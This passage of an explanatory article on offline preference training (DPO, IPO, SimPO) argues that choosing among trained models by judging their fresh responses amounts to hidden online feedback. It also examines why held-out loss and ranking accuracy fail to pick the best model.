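# Hidden online feedback in offline preference training: what evaluation and model selection add

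## Offline preference training and how its results are judged

Offline preference training adapts a language model (LM) to people's judgements using a fixed set of comparisons. Each comparison holds a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which response someone preferred. During training, the model writes no new responses and nobody makes new judgements. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, the best-known method of this kind, and cited as an advantage that it eliminates "sampling from the LM during fine-tuning".

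Suppose a team trains twenty models on a public dataset of comparisons, varying the learning rate and penalty strength. The team has each model answer the 805 prompts of a popular benchmark, uses a stronger language model to judge the answers against a baseline's, and publishes the top scorer as the result of an offline method. No training step used a fresh response, but the team collected 16,100 judgements of fresh responses and used them to choose which model to publish. How much this selection raises the reported score, and how much of the gain is real, depends on how the training and judging work.

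### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference training starts from a model that has learned to predict text and then, through supervised fine-tuning, to imitate good example responses. Researchers keep a frozen copy of this fine-tuned model, called the reference model, and measure how far later training moves the model from it. In the standard recipe for making preference pairs, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt, and human raters or another AI model mark the better one. Public datasets do not always fit this recipe. For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 conversations released by the AI company Anthropic, in which an unidentified large model had written both final responses, so they had to make their own reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

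The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with a reward model, a network that learns from the pairs to give any response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices: a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model so as to raise

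$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same response. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the model in training writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty, which is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the language model will learn to produce odd responses that happen to score well.

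### The DPO loss on one pair

DPO aims at the same objective without the reward model and without the sampling. The trick is that the objective has an exact solution. For a given reward, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response to make the probabilities add to one. Nobody can compute that sum. But solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that anyone can compute from the dataset:

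$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right),$$

averaged over all pairs. The preferred response is $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. Each fraction measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of one response since the start, and the square bracket, call it the gap, measures how much more it has favoured the winner than the loser. β scales the gap, $\sigma$ turns it into the probability that the winner wins, and the minus log makes the loss small when that probability is high. No KL term appears: as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, the reference model in the denominators carries that constraint implicitly.

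Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −48, so it slightly favours the rejected one. Before training, neither value has changed from the reference, so the gap is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. After some training, the preferred response has risen by 2 to −48 and the rejected one has fallen by 4 to −52, so the gap is 6. With β at 0.1, the scaled gap is 0.6, $\sigma(0.6)$ is 0.65, and the loss has fallen to 0.44.

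If training had instead lowered the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and that of the rejected one by 8, the gap would still be 6 and the loss still 0.44. Both responses would then be less likely than before, and the lost probability would have gone to responses outside the pair, which the loss does not measure. This also happens with real models, and Lambert describes it as one of DPO's core issues in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The loss also depends on β. Recomputing it for the same trained model with β at 0.5 gives 0.05 instead of 0.44, although the model's responses have not changed. So a team cannot choose β by looking for the lowest loss.

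DPO also has no natural stopping point. A dataset usually holds a single verdict on each pair, so as far as the data go the winner wins every time, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that in this case the best solution drives the rejected response to probability zero whatever the value of β. Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives the gap a target. Leaving out a constant factor, and writing β where they write τ, the loss is

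$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\text{gap} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

When β is 0.1, the target gap is 5. The gap for the pair above is 6, so IPO would narrow it, while DPO would keep widening it.

### The same loss with fresh responses

Neither formula specifies where the two responses come from, so the same loss can be used offline and online. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact in the main controlled comparison of the two. In its offline runs, each pair comes from the fixed dataset. In its online runs, the current model writes two responses to a prompt, and a preference model (a reward model that reads both responses together) picks the winner. The pair goes into the same loss, the update changes the model slightly, and the updated model writes the next pair. Such data are called on-policy because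 the model being trained wrote them. (The paper prints the IPO target as β/2, which conflicts with its own remark that a larger β regularises more. The form in the original IPO paper is consistent with that remark.)

As a check, Tang and colleagues saved every pair that an online run had generated and gave them, in the original order, to the offline procedure. It reproduced the online run, up to numerical noise from the hardware, so the two kinds of training differ only in their data. That difference matters for the stray probability in the example above. If a model drifts towards a bad response that the dataset does not contain, online training will eventually sample that response, have it judged and make it less likely, while offline training will not. The preference model learned from the same dataset that the offline runs used, so no human gave new labels in either case, but online training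 still did better in these experiments.

### The numbers that someone has to choose

Hyperparameters are settings that training does not learn. For DPO, they include the learning rate, β and the number of steps, which must be chosen before training starts, and the decoding temperature, which must be chosen before the result is evaluated. A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameters for a training run.

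The learning rate sets how far the model's parameters move at each step. The model barely changes if the rate is too low and is badly damaged if it is too high. Lambert recalls that DPO caught on only after a delay, while people worked out which data to use and found that the learning rate had to be surprisingly low. Rafailov and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ by default, and Tang and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ with a different family of models. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 in most experiments and to 0.5 for summarising forum posts, and Lambert advises that the best value depends on both the model and the data. The number of steps matters because the DPO loss keeps falling after the responses stop improving. Tang and colleagues found that in both kinds of training, the share of comparisons a model wins first rises and then falls as the model moves away from its reference.

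Decoding temperature, which is not part of training, controls how randomly a model picks each next word when it answers. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely word. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the DPO model beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time at temperature zero, compared with 57% for a PPO model. At high temperatures, the PPO model could fall to the base model's level. Results reported at a single temperature therefore depend on which temperature the evaluators chose.

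Papers disagree about how much tuning offline preference training needs. Rafailov and colleagues described their results as needing almost no tuning, and said they had not meaningfully tuned β for summarisation. A year later, *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduced a rival offline method of the same name. Meng and colleagues called tuning crucial for every offline method they tried, including DPO, and suspected that earlier papers had published weak baselines because they had tuned too little. They tested nine methods in four set-ups, so their experience is probably the better guide to ordinary practice. They also tried five decoding temperatures on a DPO model before fixing one for all methods in that set-up, a search that makes sense only with fresh responses and some way of scoring them.

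Researchers were scoring fresh responses from the beginning of offline preference training. For an experiment on writing positive film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues made 22 training runs across several methods. After every hundred steps, they had each model complete a set of test prompts and scored the completions with the sentiment classifier that had also labelled the training pairs. They used the scores only for measurement, plotting the whole range of results without selecting a model, but the same scores would have been enough to select one.

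### Judges, win rates and three benchmarks

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so researchers report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's. The judge is usually another language model, because people are slow and expensive. Rafailov and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4, with human volunteers and found that it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. However, the wording of the request to GPT-4 changed which method won. When asked only which summary was better, it preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 47% of the time. When also asked to prefer concise summaries, it chose DPO's 54% of the time, while humans chose them 58% of the time. GPT-4 liked longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and the researchers used the second wording for their main results because it came closer to the human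 judgments.

Most published comparisons of offline methods use a few public benchmarks, three of which matter most here. The settings for the first two are the ones Meng and colleagues list.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Compared with | Judge | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805, from five datasets | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled win rate |
| Arena-Hard | 500 technical problems | An earlier GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
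| Chatbot Arena | Whatever users type | Another, unnamed model | The users | Rating computed from votes |

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the length control in AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, and *RainbowPO* (2024) summarises the procedure. A logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the prompt, the model, and the difference in length between the two responses. The score is the average prediction when the length difference is set to zero. In Meng and colleagues' results, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with DPO has a raw win rate of 37.9% and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus has 29.1%, but the Llama responses are about a third longer. After the correction, the two are nearly equal, at 40.3% and 40.5%.

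These automatic benchmarks rank models much as Chatbot Arena's users do, which is the case for trusting them. *RainbowPO* reports a rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena of 0.98 with length control and 0.93 without. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which presents Arena-Hard, reports 98.6% agreement with the Arena's rankings, at 20 dollars per evaluation. Those figures come from leaderboards that include both weak and strong models. They are much weaker evidence that a benchmark can order twenty near-identical models from one hyperparameter search. Chance alone can change that order, since a win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points on 805 prompts and up to 2.2 on 500. At 20 dollars each, a team can score all twenty models for 400 dollars. Chatbot Arena is not a neutral standard either, given the undisclosed private testing and selective reporting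 of scores that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigates.

All three benchmarks are old by the standards of the field. Chatbot Arena and the first AlpacaEval date from 2023, and Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval's length correction from 2024. Evaluation of the strongest models now focuses on long tasks in which a model works as an agent. According to a lecture in the RLHF Book, *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, and the differences between their benchmark scores were too small to show which one to use. For chat, FutureAGI, a company that sells evaluation tools, described AlpacaEval 2 as mostly saturated in May 2026 and recommended a version of Chatbot Arena that corrects for style. It named Arena-Hard-Auto v2 as the replacement for the original AlpacaEval.

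A vendor's glossary is weak evidence of what researchers use, and AlpacaEval is saturated for the top models but not for small ones. Wizwand's results tracker, *Chat on AlpacaEval Length Controlled (test)*, still listed new results in May 2026, with scores between 8% and 28% for models of about 8 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues compared their nine methods on models of roughly that size, where a good search still has plenty of room to raise the score.

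## What counts as online feedback

A team that trains twenty models on a fixed dataset and publishes the one that scores highest can call its method offline, because the usual definition depends only on where the training responses come from. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defines online learning as training on samples from the current model, and offline learning as training on fixed samples from the reference model. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) likewise defines online preference optimization by its use of data refreshed from the current model. Neither definition depends on who judges the responses or whether the judge adds preferences missing from the dataset.

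### Fresh samples and new preferences

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, came close to separating on-policy generation from online feedback. At every step of their method, the current model writes two responses and a second language model, the annotator, picks the better one. Their table of related methods has a column for each property, but all six methods in it have either both or neither. The formal definition in the appendix combines the two again. It defines training as online when the current model writes the responses and an accessible preference function, which may be a person, a language model or a reward model, ranks them. Guo and colleagues noted that a reward model trained on old pairs never gets feedback on the new responses, but they still counted its scores as online feedback.

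If the reward model learned only from the dataset, its scores contain no new preferences. Let $W$ stand for what the relevant people would prefer on any pair of responses, $D$ for the dataset and $S$ for the judgements of fresh responses. The information that $D$ and $S$ together give about $W$ splits into two parts:

$$I(W; D, S) = I(W; D) + I(W; S \mid D).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The last term is the new preference information. A reward model fitted only to $D$ knows nothing about $W$ except through $D$, so the term is zero however many responses it scores. An outside judge, such as a person or GPT-4, has other knowledge of what people like, and the term is then usually positive. (Strictly, the formula should also condition on the pretrained network from which the reward model starts, since that network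 has absorbed a good deal about human taste.)

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* using the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information to it. They also proved that, under idealised conditions, training online against such a reward model and training offline on the pairs produce the same final model. They then tested the claim on summarising forum posts. For each prompt in the dataset, the model wrote 25 summaries, a reward model trained on the same pairs ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new pair for DPO. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the offline runs, and the hyperparameters were also the same. GPT-4o, acting as judge, still preferred the online results. A round of this training, with no further human labels, also improved a model that had already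 finished offline DPO.

So fresh samples can help without new preferences. Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler to learn than writing one. If so, training through a reward model would narrow the search to models that do well under some simple standard of quality, and online training would make better use of the preferences already in the dataset.

The source of the preferences also matters. Guo and colleagues kept the sampling fixed and changed the annotator. With the large version of Google's PaLM 2 as annotator, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82% of comparisons, as judged by another Google model, Gemini Pro. With the extra-small version, it won only 36%, although human raters scored the two methods about equally, at 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5. In another run, a reward model from one of their baselines replaced the annotator, and the resulting model won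 fewer than 30% of comparisons against the one trained with the large annotator's direct feedback. This shows that two runs can sample from the current model in the same way and still perform very differently, but it does not isolate the effect of new information, because the reward model may have been a poorer judge.

A dataset can also gain new preferences without any new responses. For a controlled experiment, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) used a ranking model called PairRM to relabel the existing responses in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. This was meant to keep the judge constant while varying the source of the responses.

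Offline training also receives new preferences when an outside judge's verdicts are used to choose between finished models. *SP^2DPO* (2026) presents a variant of DPO that gives each pair its own β, computed "entirely offline" from another model's annotations. Its baseline is ordinary DPO with β set to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, whichever gives the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which is also the paper's primary measure of success. Judgements of fresh responses therefore decided which version of the baseline the paper reports, even though the baseline never trained on those responses.

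### Four settings from offline reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning had to resolve the same confusion. In that field, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, an environment responds to the actions with rewards, and offline training uses only a log of past behaviour. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, observed that papers labelled offline allowed different amounts of contact with the environment. They distinguished four settings by what happens before and after deployment, which is when the trained policy starts to act. The last column of the table translates each setting into preference training.

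| Setting | In offline reinforcement learning | In preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Train one policy, deploy it and never adapt it | Train one configuration fixed in advance and release it before anyone judges its responses |
| Selection before deployment | Train a set of policies, try them in the environment a limited number of times and deploy the best | Train several configurations, have a judge compare their fresh responses and release the winner |
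| Selection after deployment | Deploy one of a set, then switch policies according to performance | Release one of several models, then switch according to users' ratings |
| Offline-to-online | Train one policy offline, deploy it and fine-tune it on what happens | Train with DPO, then continue training on judged responses of the model's own |

Jackson and colleagues found that many offline papers use selection before deployment without saying so. These papers report a final score after extensive tuning in the environment that the method is supposed to do without. Jackson and colleagues cite two papers and give no count, so "many" is their judgement after reimplementing a dozen of these algorithms, not a survey result. They object that tuning budgets differ between papers and usually go unreported, which makes the scores hard to compare. Papers also tend to assume an accurate score for every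 candidate, however many trials that takes. Jackson and colleagues therefore fix the number of trials in their own tuning experiments and let each trial return a single noisy result.

Jackson and colleagues also noticed that a method's name can cover different hyperparameter ranges on different tasks, so that each task in effect gets its own method. They define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter. This definition is useful for SimPO, whose loss includes a target margin, the lead that the preferred response should have over the rejected one. Meng and colleagues ended up with a margin of 0.3 in one of their four set-ups and 1.6 in another. SimPO is still one method under this definition, because both values come from one declared range, but the method then includes the search over that range and the judgements that guided it.

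A description of a preference-training result should state both its setting in the taxonomy and the data used to train the judge, because the setting alone doesn't show whether training brought in new preferences. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment reveals the true reward, so every trial brings new information. Tang and colleagues point out that online preference training against a learned reward model has no access to the true reward. When Swamy and colleagues continued training a finished DPO model on its own summaries, the procedure matched the offline-to-online setting but added no new preferences.

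Deployment is harder to translate. For a company it is the release of a model, and for a research paper the nearest equivalent is the final benchmark score. A team that tunes on the benchmark uses the same prompts to choose the model and to report its quality. Jackson and colleagues avoid this by using a few noisy trials to choose a policy and then reporting that policy's average over many trials.

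### Hard cases

Judgements of fresh responses count here as selection feedback if they affect the released model or published method only by informing a choice among candidates. The practical test is whether different judgements could have led the team to release or publish something else.

If a team fixes its settings, trains one model, scores it once and publishes the score whatever it is, the judgements measure the model without changing anything, so this is the zero-shot setting. The same holds for researchers who test a whole grid of settings and publish all of it. *AdaDPO* (2026) analyses its full grid of 16 combinations of learning rate and β, which is measurement, but its main comparison involves selection because it uses the strongest combination for each method. Even a single evaluation is no longer just measurement if a bad score would have led the team to change the learning rate.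 Readers cannot check afterwards what the team would have done, which is a good reason for researchers to declare their settings in advance.

The same set of runs can produce both kinds of number. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) has one table of each method's peak win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 questions across all values of β. Another table gives the win rate at the point where the model does best on LM Harness, a collection of tests with answer keys. The peak win rate is fully a selected score. The win rate in the other table was chosen using the answer keys, which add information about correct answers that the preference dataset lacks, but it was not picked for being high.

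**Defaults copied from another paper.** Meng and colleagues took two of their AlpacaEval decoding temperatures from other teams' models already entered on the benchmark: 0.7 from Zephyr and 0.5 from a model by the company Snorkel. For Llama 3, they used 0.9 in both set-ups, although they had run their temperature search in only one. Copying a setting requires no new judgements, but if the earlier team chose its temperature because it scored well on AlpacaEval, the copying team still benefits from that team's selection feedback on the same benchmark.

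A workable rule is to count inherited settings as online feedback when their source tuned them on the benchmark that the new paper reports, and to record them separately from the team's own evaluations. Without this rule, an online evaluation budget, which counts tested models or trials, would show zero for a configuration that an earlier team had tuned at length. If every inherited setting counted, no training would be offline, since almost every default learning rate goes back to someone's evaluation of a trained model.

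**A reward model trained on the same data.** Suppose the team scores its twenty models only with a reward model fitted to the training pairs. The search uses online evaluation because all twenty models write fresh responses, but it adds no new preferences, for the reason Swamy and colleagues gave. Selecting a model this way may still improve the one released. In their tests of picking the best of several responses, a separate reward model chose better than a DPO model that scored responses by its own probabilities, even though both had learned from the same pairs.

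This exemption does not cover off-the-shelf reward models trained on other people's comparisons, and it weakens if the reward model starts from a stronger pretrained network than the model being trained. A team that selects with a ranker such as PairRM is using an outside judge that takes little compute to run.

Meng and colleagues describe their work as exclusively offline, but in the set-ups they call Instruct, the model about to be trained wrote the responses in its own training data. They kept only the prompts from UltraFeedback, sampled five responses to each from that model, and scored them with PairRM. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. They made the dataset in a single pass and then trained on it without further sampling.

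This set-up fits the definition of offline preference training, though Meng and colleagues fairly call it "closer to an on-policy setting". Guo and colleagues distinguish the initial mismatch between the dataset's author and the starting model from the mismatch that grows as training changes the model. Self-generated data remove only the initial mismatch. Repeating the procedure with the updated model would give iterative DPO, which Guo and colleagues list as online.

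Swamy and colleagues used almost the same method as Meng and colleagues but called it online DPO. The starting model writes several responses to each prompt, a scoring model ranks them, and DPO trains on the best and worst. Swamy and colleagues used 25 responses per prompt and a scoring model fitted to the existing preferences, while Meng and colleagues used 5 responses and a ready-made scoring model, PairRM. The run called offline therefore received a new preference for every prompt, while the run called online received none. The usual label would mislead a reader who wanted to know how much outside judgement went into each model.

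PairRM's labels for these pairs are training feedback because they enter the loss directly. The choice of ranker added selection feedback. Meng and colleagues also tried a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, found that it gave significantly better results, and used it for their top-scoring model. They could only have learned that ArmoRM worked better by evaluating models trained on each ranker's labels.

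A more recent example is *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents an 8-billion-parameter research agent "developed entirely offline". After supervised fine-tuning, the agent attempted each research task several times and a language model scored the attempts. Pairing each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst gave up to four pairs per task, and about 21,000 in all. Zhou and colleagues report that 50 steps of online reinforcement learning cost them about $350 in search fees, and they put the search cost of training with their own method at zero. But the agent answers questions by searching the web, so it presumably had to search to produce those attempts. Their method moves the interaction to before training begins and limits it to one round. That may well be cheaper and easier to reproduce, but it still requires interaction.

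### The argument in five premises

The suspicion that hidden feedback flatters offline methods combines several claims, and the evidence for them differs in strength. In full, the argument runs:

1. Measures taken on the fixed dataset do not identify the best configuration.
2. Developers therefore choose configurations by judging fresh responses.
3. Those judgements carry preference information that the dataset lacks.
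4. Choosing by them raises reported scores.
5. It raises the scores of offline methods more than those of online methods.

Teams judge fresh responses when choosing β because the DPO loss cannot guide that choice (Premise 1). Only experiments can show whether some other measure computed on the dataset would work. If one did, teams could stop judging fresh responses and lose little, but the results they had already published would still have depended on those judgements.

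The evidence for premise 2 is good but incomplete. *SP^2DPO*, *AdaDPO* and Meng and colleagues all report offline results after a search scored on fresh responses. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, includes sweeps over learning rate, β and batch size, scored partly by other language models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Even Guo and colleagues, whose table marks offline DPO as having no online feedback, picked their best offline model by reading its outputs and by its win rate under Gemini Pro. They had reason to, because the win rate of their offline run on summarisation fell sharply after about 3,500 steps. These examples establish that the practice is common, but nobody has counted how many papers follow it.

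Premise 3 is true whenever the judge has information that the dataset lacks, as human readers, GPT-4 and off-the-shelf reward models do. But little of this information reaches the model. Choosing one of twenty finished models conveys at most $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits, even if the choice rests on 16,100 judgements, whereas a dataset of 170,000 comparisons can convey up to 170,000 bits. The few bits from selection can still matter a lot, for instance if they show that a learning rate has ruined the model.

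Premises 2 and 3 are enough to show that "offline" misdescribes the process that produced the published model, because someone chose that model using preferences from outside the dataset. The description is inaccurate whether or not that choice raised the score.

Choosing between candidate models requires new judgements for each one, because no one can label a response before the model has written it. This is a reason to count model selection as online feedback, though there is a reasonable objection. Almost every machine-learning system is tuned on validation data, and nobody calls an image classifier "online" because its developers picked the best of twenty. But image labels exist before the classifier does, and one labelled set serves every candidate. Part of the appeal of training preference models on a fixed dataset was that it avoided collecting new judgements.

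The label "offline training" is accurate if it describes only the training algorithm, since DPO removes sampling during fine-tuning. But it can mislead readers who take it to describe the whole process that led to the published model. "Offline training with online selection" would describe that process accurately.

Premise 4 is needed to conclude that a score is too high. Part of that premise is arithmetic, because the best of twenty scores cannot be lower than their average. How much higher it is, and how much of the difference is real improvement (selection gain) rather than luck on the test prompts (selection bias), are empirical questions. The increase may not carry over in full when the final judge differs from the one that guided the search. For example, the sweeps in *Apertus 1.5* used a Llama and a Qwen model as judges, while the report's main comparisons used GPT judges.

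Even a large increase would not show that offline methods look too good beside online ones, because developers of online methods tune them too. Write $a$ for the average score of a method's configurations and $g$ for what selection adds. The published lead of online training is then

$$(a_{\text{on}} - a_{\text{off}}) + (g_{\text{on}} - g_{\text{off}}).$$

Suppose online training averages 36 points and offline training averages 30. If selection adds 5 points to each, the lead stays at 6. If it adds 5 to offline training and only 1 to online, the lead shrinks to 2, and offline training looks closer to online training than it is on average. Only premise 5 makes the second bracket negative.

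Premise 5 does not follow from the other four, and tuning practice varies too much to settle whether it is true. Guo and colleagues picked the best model for both offline and online training, and the sweeps in *Apertus 1.5* cover both offline and online DPO. Tang and colleagues pooled many hyperparameter settings for offline training but used one fixed setting for online training. Online training still performed better, although this design should favour offline training.

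## Why measures taken on the fixed dataset do not pick the best model

A developer who wants to choose among twenty trained models without judging new responses can hold back some of the comparisons before training and test each model on them. This takes almost no extra work, because the labels already exist. Two scores are easy to compute on the held-out pairs, the loss and the ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which the model favours the preferred response. If choosing by either score gave the model that writes the best responses, premise 1 would be false and the hidden feedback would be unnecessary.

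### Choosing by held-out loss

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, ran the most direct test. They trained five sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with DPO, trying a grid of learning rates and β values at each size. They scored the finished models on four chat benchmarks with a language model as judge, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard among them, and on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following that need no judge. They then measured how much a developer would lose by taking the configuration with the lowest validation loss:

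$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{chosen score}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}.$$

A regret of 0 means the developer chose the best configuration in the grid, and 1 means the worst. Averaged over the five sizes, choosing by loss gave a regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the other tests. Choosing at random would give about 0.5 if the scores in a grid were spread evenly. A bad choice can leave the model worse than it was before DPO, since the worst configurations scored below the starting model.

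The loss depends on β, as the worked example of the DPO loss showed, so comparing losses across the whole grid is not quite fair. Mahadik and colleagues therefore also ranked learning rates separately within each β. The rank correlation between loss and overall benchmark score then ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on the model size. Each β had only a handful of learning rates, so these correlations are rough, but they give no sign that differences in β alone explained the poor match between loss and benchmark score.

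Lower validation loss went with better chat scores at every model size above 0.6 billion parameters, with average correlations between 0.16 and 0.50, so the loss might help a developer discard a few bad runs. At 0.6 billion, the configuration with the lowest loss had the worst chat score, but this result means little because two judges disagreed about how to rank the configurations at that size. The study also trained each configuration only once, so some of the regret comes from random variation in training that no validation measure could have predicted.

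Reusing the best settings from another model size or dataset worked no better. The best configuration at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst in the shared grid at 4 billion. When Mahadik and colleagues kept the models but switched the preference dataset to UltraFeedback, the best settings from the old dataset were the worst of the nine they compared at both 8 and 14 billion parameters.

### Choosing by ranking accuracy

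Ranking accuracy at least avoids the trouble with β. To use a language model as a classifier, Tang and colleagues compute the gap from the DPO loss for a pair of responses and use only its sign. The model counts as preferring response 1 if training has raised the log-probability of response 1 by more than that of response 2. A pair is therefore correct if training has favoured the winner over the loser by any amount.

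Tang and colleagues wanted to know whether online training did better because the preference model guiding it was a better classifier than an offline-trained policy. The preference model was the better classifier, with 70% to 90% accuracy on the training pairs, while the offline policies peaked at around 70%. But classification accuracy had little to do with the quality of a policy's responses. The online policies wrote better responses even though their accuracy stayed at about 50% or slightly below throughout training, whereas the offline policies rose from chance to between 60% and 70%.

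The online policies may have low accuracy because each update changes the responses that the model trains on, so it never fits one fixed set of pairs. The comparison within offline training matters more to a developer choosing among offline runs, and there Tang and colleagues found little correlation between accuracy and win rate. However, they plotted only one run with default settings for each kind of training, and they used training pairs, not held-out ones. Their result is good evidence against using ranking accuracy to decide when to stop a run, but weaker evidence about using it to choose a learning rate.

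*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used held-out pairs from Anthropic's public dialogue dataset. As its DPO models moved further from the reference model, accuracy on those pairs kept improving, while the win rate against the reference model, judged by GPT-5.2, peaked and then fell. The fall can be slight. In one DPO run for which the paper reports figures, the win rate peaked at 84.7% and ended at 84.4%, a difference well within chance for 1,000 test responses. A developer who chose that run's final checkpoint for its accuracy on the pairs would have lost almost none of the win rate.

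### Near the reference model and far from it

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition of ranking accuracy. It leaves out the reference model and counts a pair as correct only if the trained model gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one.

The two definitions can disagree. In the earlier example, the reference model gave the preferred response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −48. Suppose training moves them to −49.5 and −48.5. The gap relative to the reference model is now 1, so Tang and colleagues would count the pair as correct. Chen and colleagues would not, because the model is still more likely to write the rejected response. For them to count it as correct, the gap has to exceed 2. With β at 0.1, the loss on the pair would have to fall from 0.69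 to below 0.60. If the reference model had favoured the rejected response by 50 instead of 2, the loss would have to fall below 0.007.

Chen and colleagues proved the general form of this relation and found that DPO seldom reaches that point. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data, with three random seeds each. In the Pythia run they show in detail, when validation loss reached its minimum, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Released models also score poorly. Zephyr-7B-DPO, an early open chat model, ranked only 42% of the pairs correctly in one validation set, or 54% after correcting for length. Chen and colleagues say they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality.

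One study compared ranking accuracy with win rate by following a Pythia 2.8B model through an epoch of DPO and having GPT-4 judge 500 of its responses at each stage. It also trained variants of DPO with nine weights on the reference model's part of the loss, which is closer to a hyperparameter search. In both experiments, accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's parameters were close to their starting values. Further from those values, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling at that point, so a developer who stopped training when the loss started to rise would have stopped too late.

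The experiment used one small model and took its prompts from the training set, but He and colleagues saw the same pattern on held-out pairs two years later. The pattern suggests a possible compromise, which is to trust ranking accuracy only among models that have stayed near the reference model. Measuring KL divergence takes fresh responses but no judge, so a developer could enforce such a limit with little work. It is harder to know where to set the limit. Tang and colleagues found that win rates peaked at a similar KL divergence for models of two sizes, so a developer could conceivably find the limit on a small model and reuse it on a large one. But Tang and colleagues also warn that the two sizes' KL values are not comparable, because each size has its own reference model. Someone would also still have to judge the small model's responses.

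### The argument that only win rate counts

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, offer a theoretical reason for these failures. They ask which ways of scoring a model could be justified by preference data alone. In their set-up, the model and a fixed competitor (the anchor) each respond to a prompt, and a judge prefers the model's response with some probability. They put two conditions on a score.

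Preference-consistency concerns the simplest case, with one prompt and with a model and an anchor that each always give the same response. There, the score must rise whenever the judge becomes more likely to prefer the model's response. Prevalence-consistency concerns mixtures. If a model behaves like model A 30% of the time and like model B 70% of the time, its score must be 0.3 times A's score plus 0.7 times B's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of anchors. Since any model is a mixture of models that always give one response, the two conditions together fix the form of the score:

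$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\mathrm{anchor}}\Big[h\big(P(y\text{ beats }y_0\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

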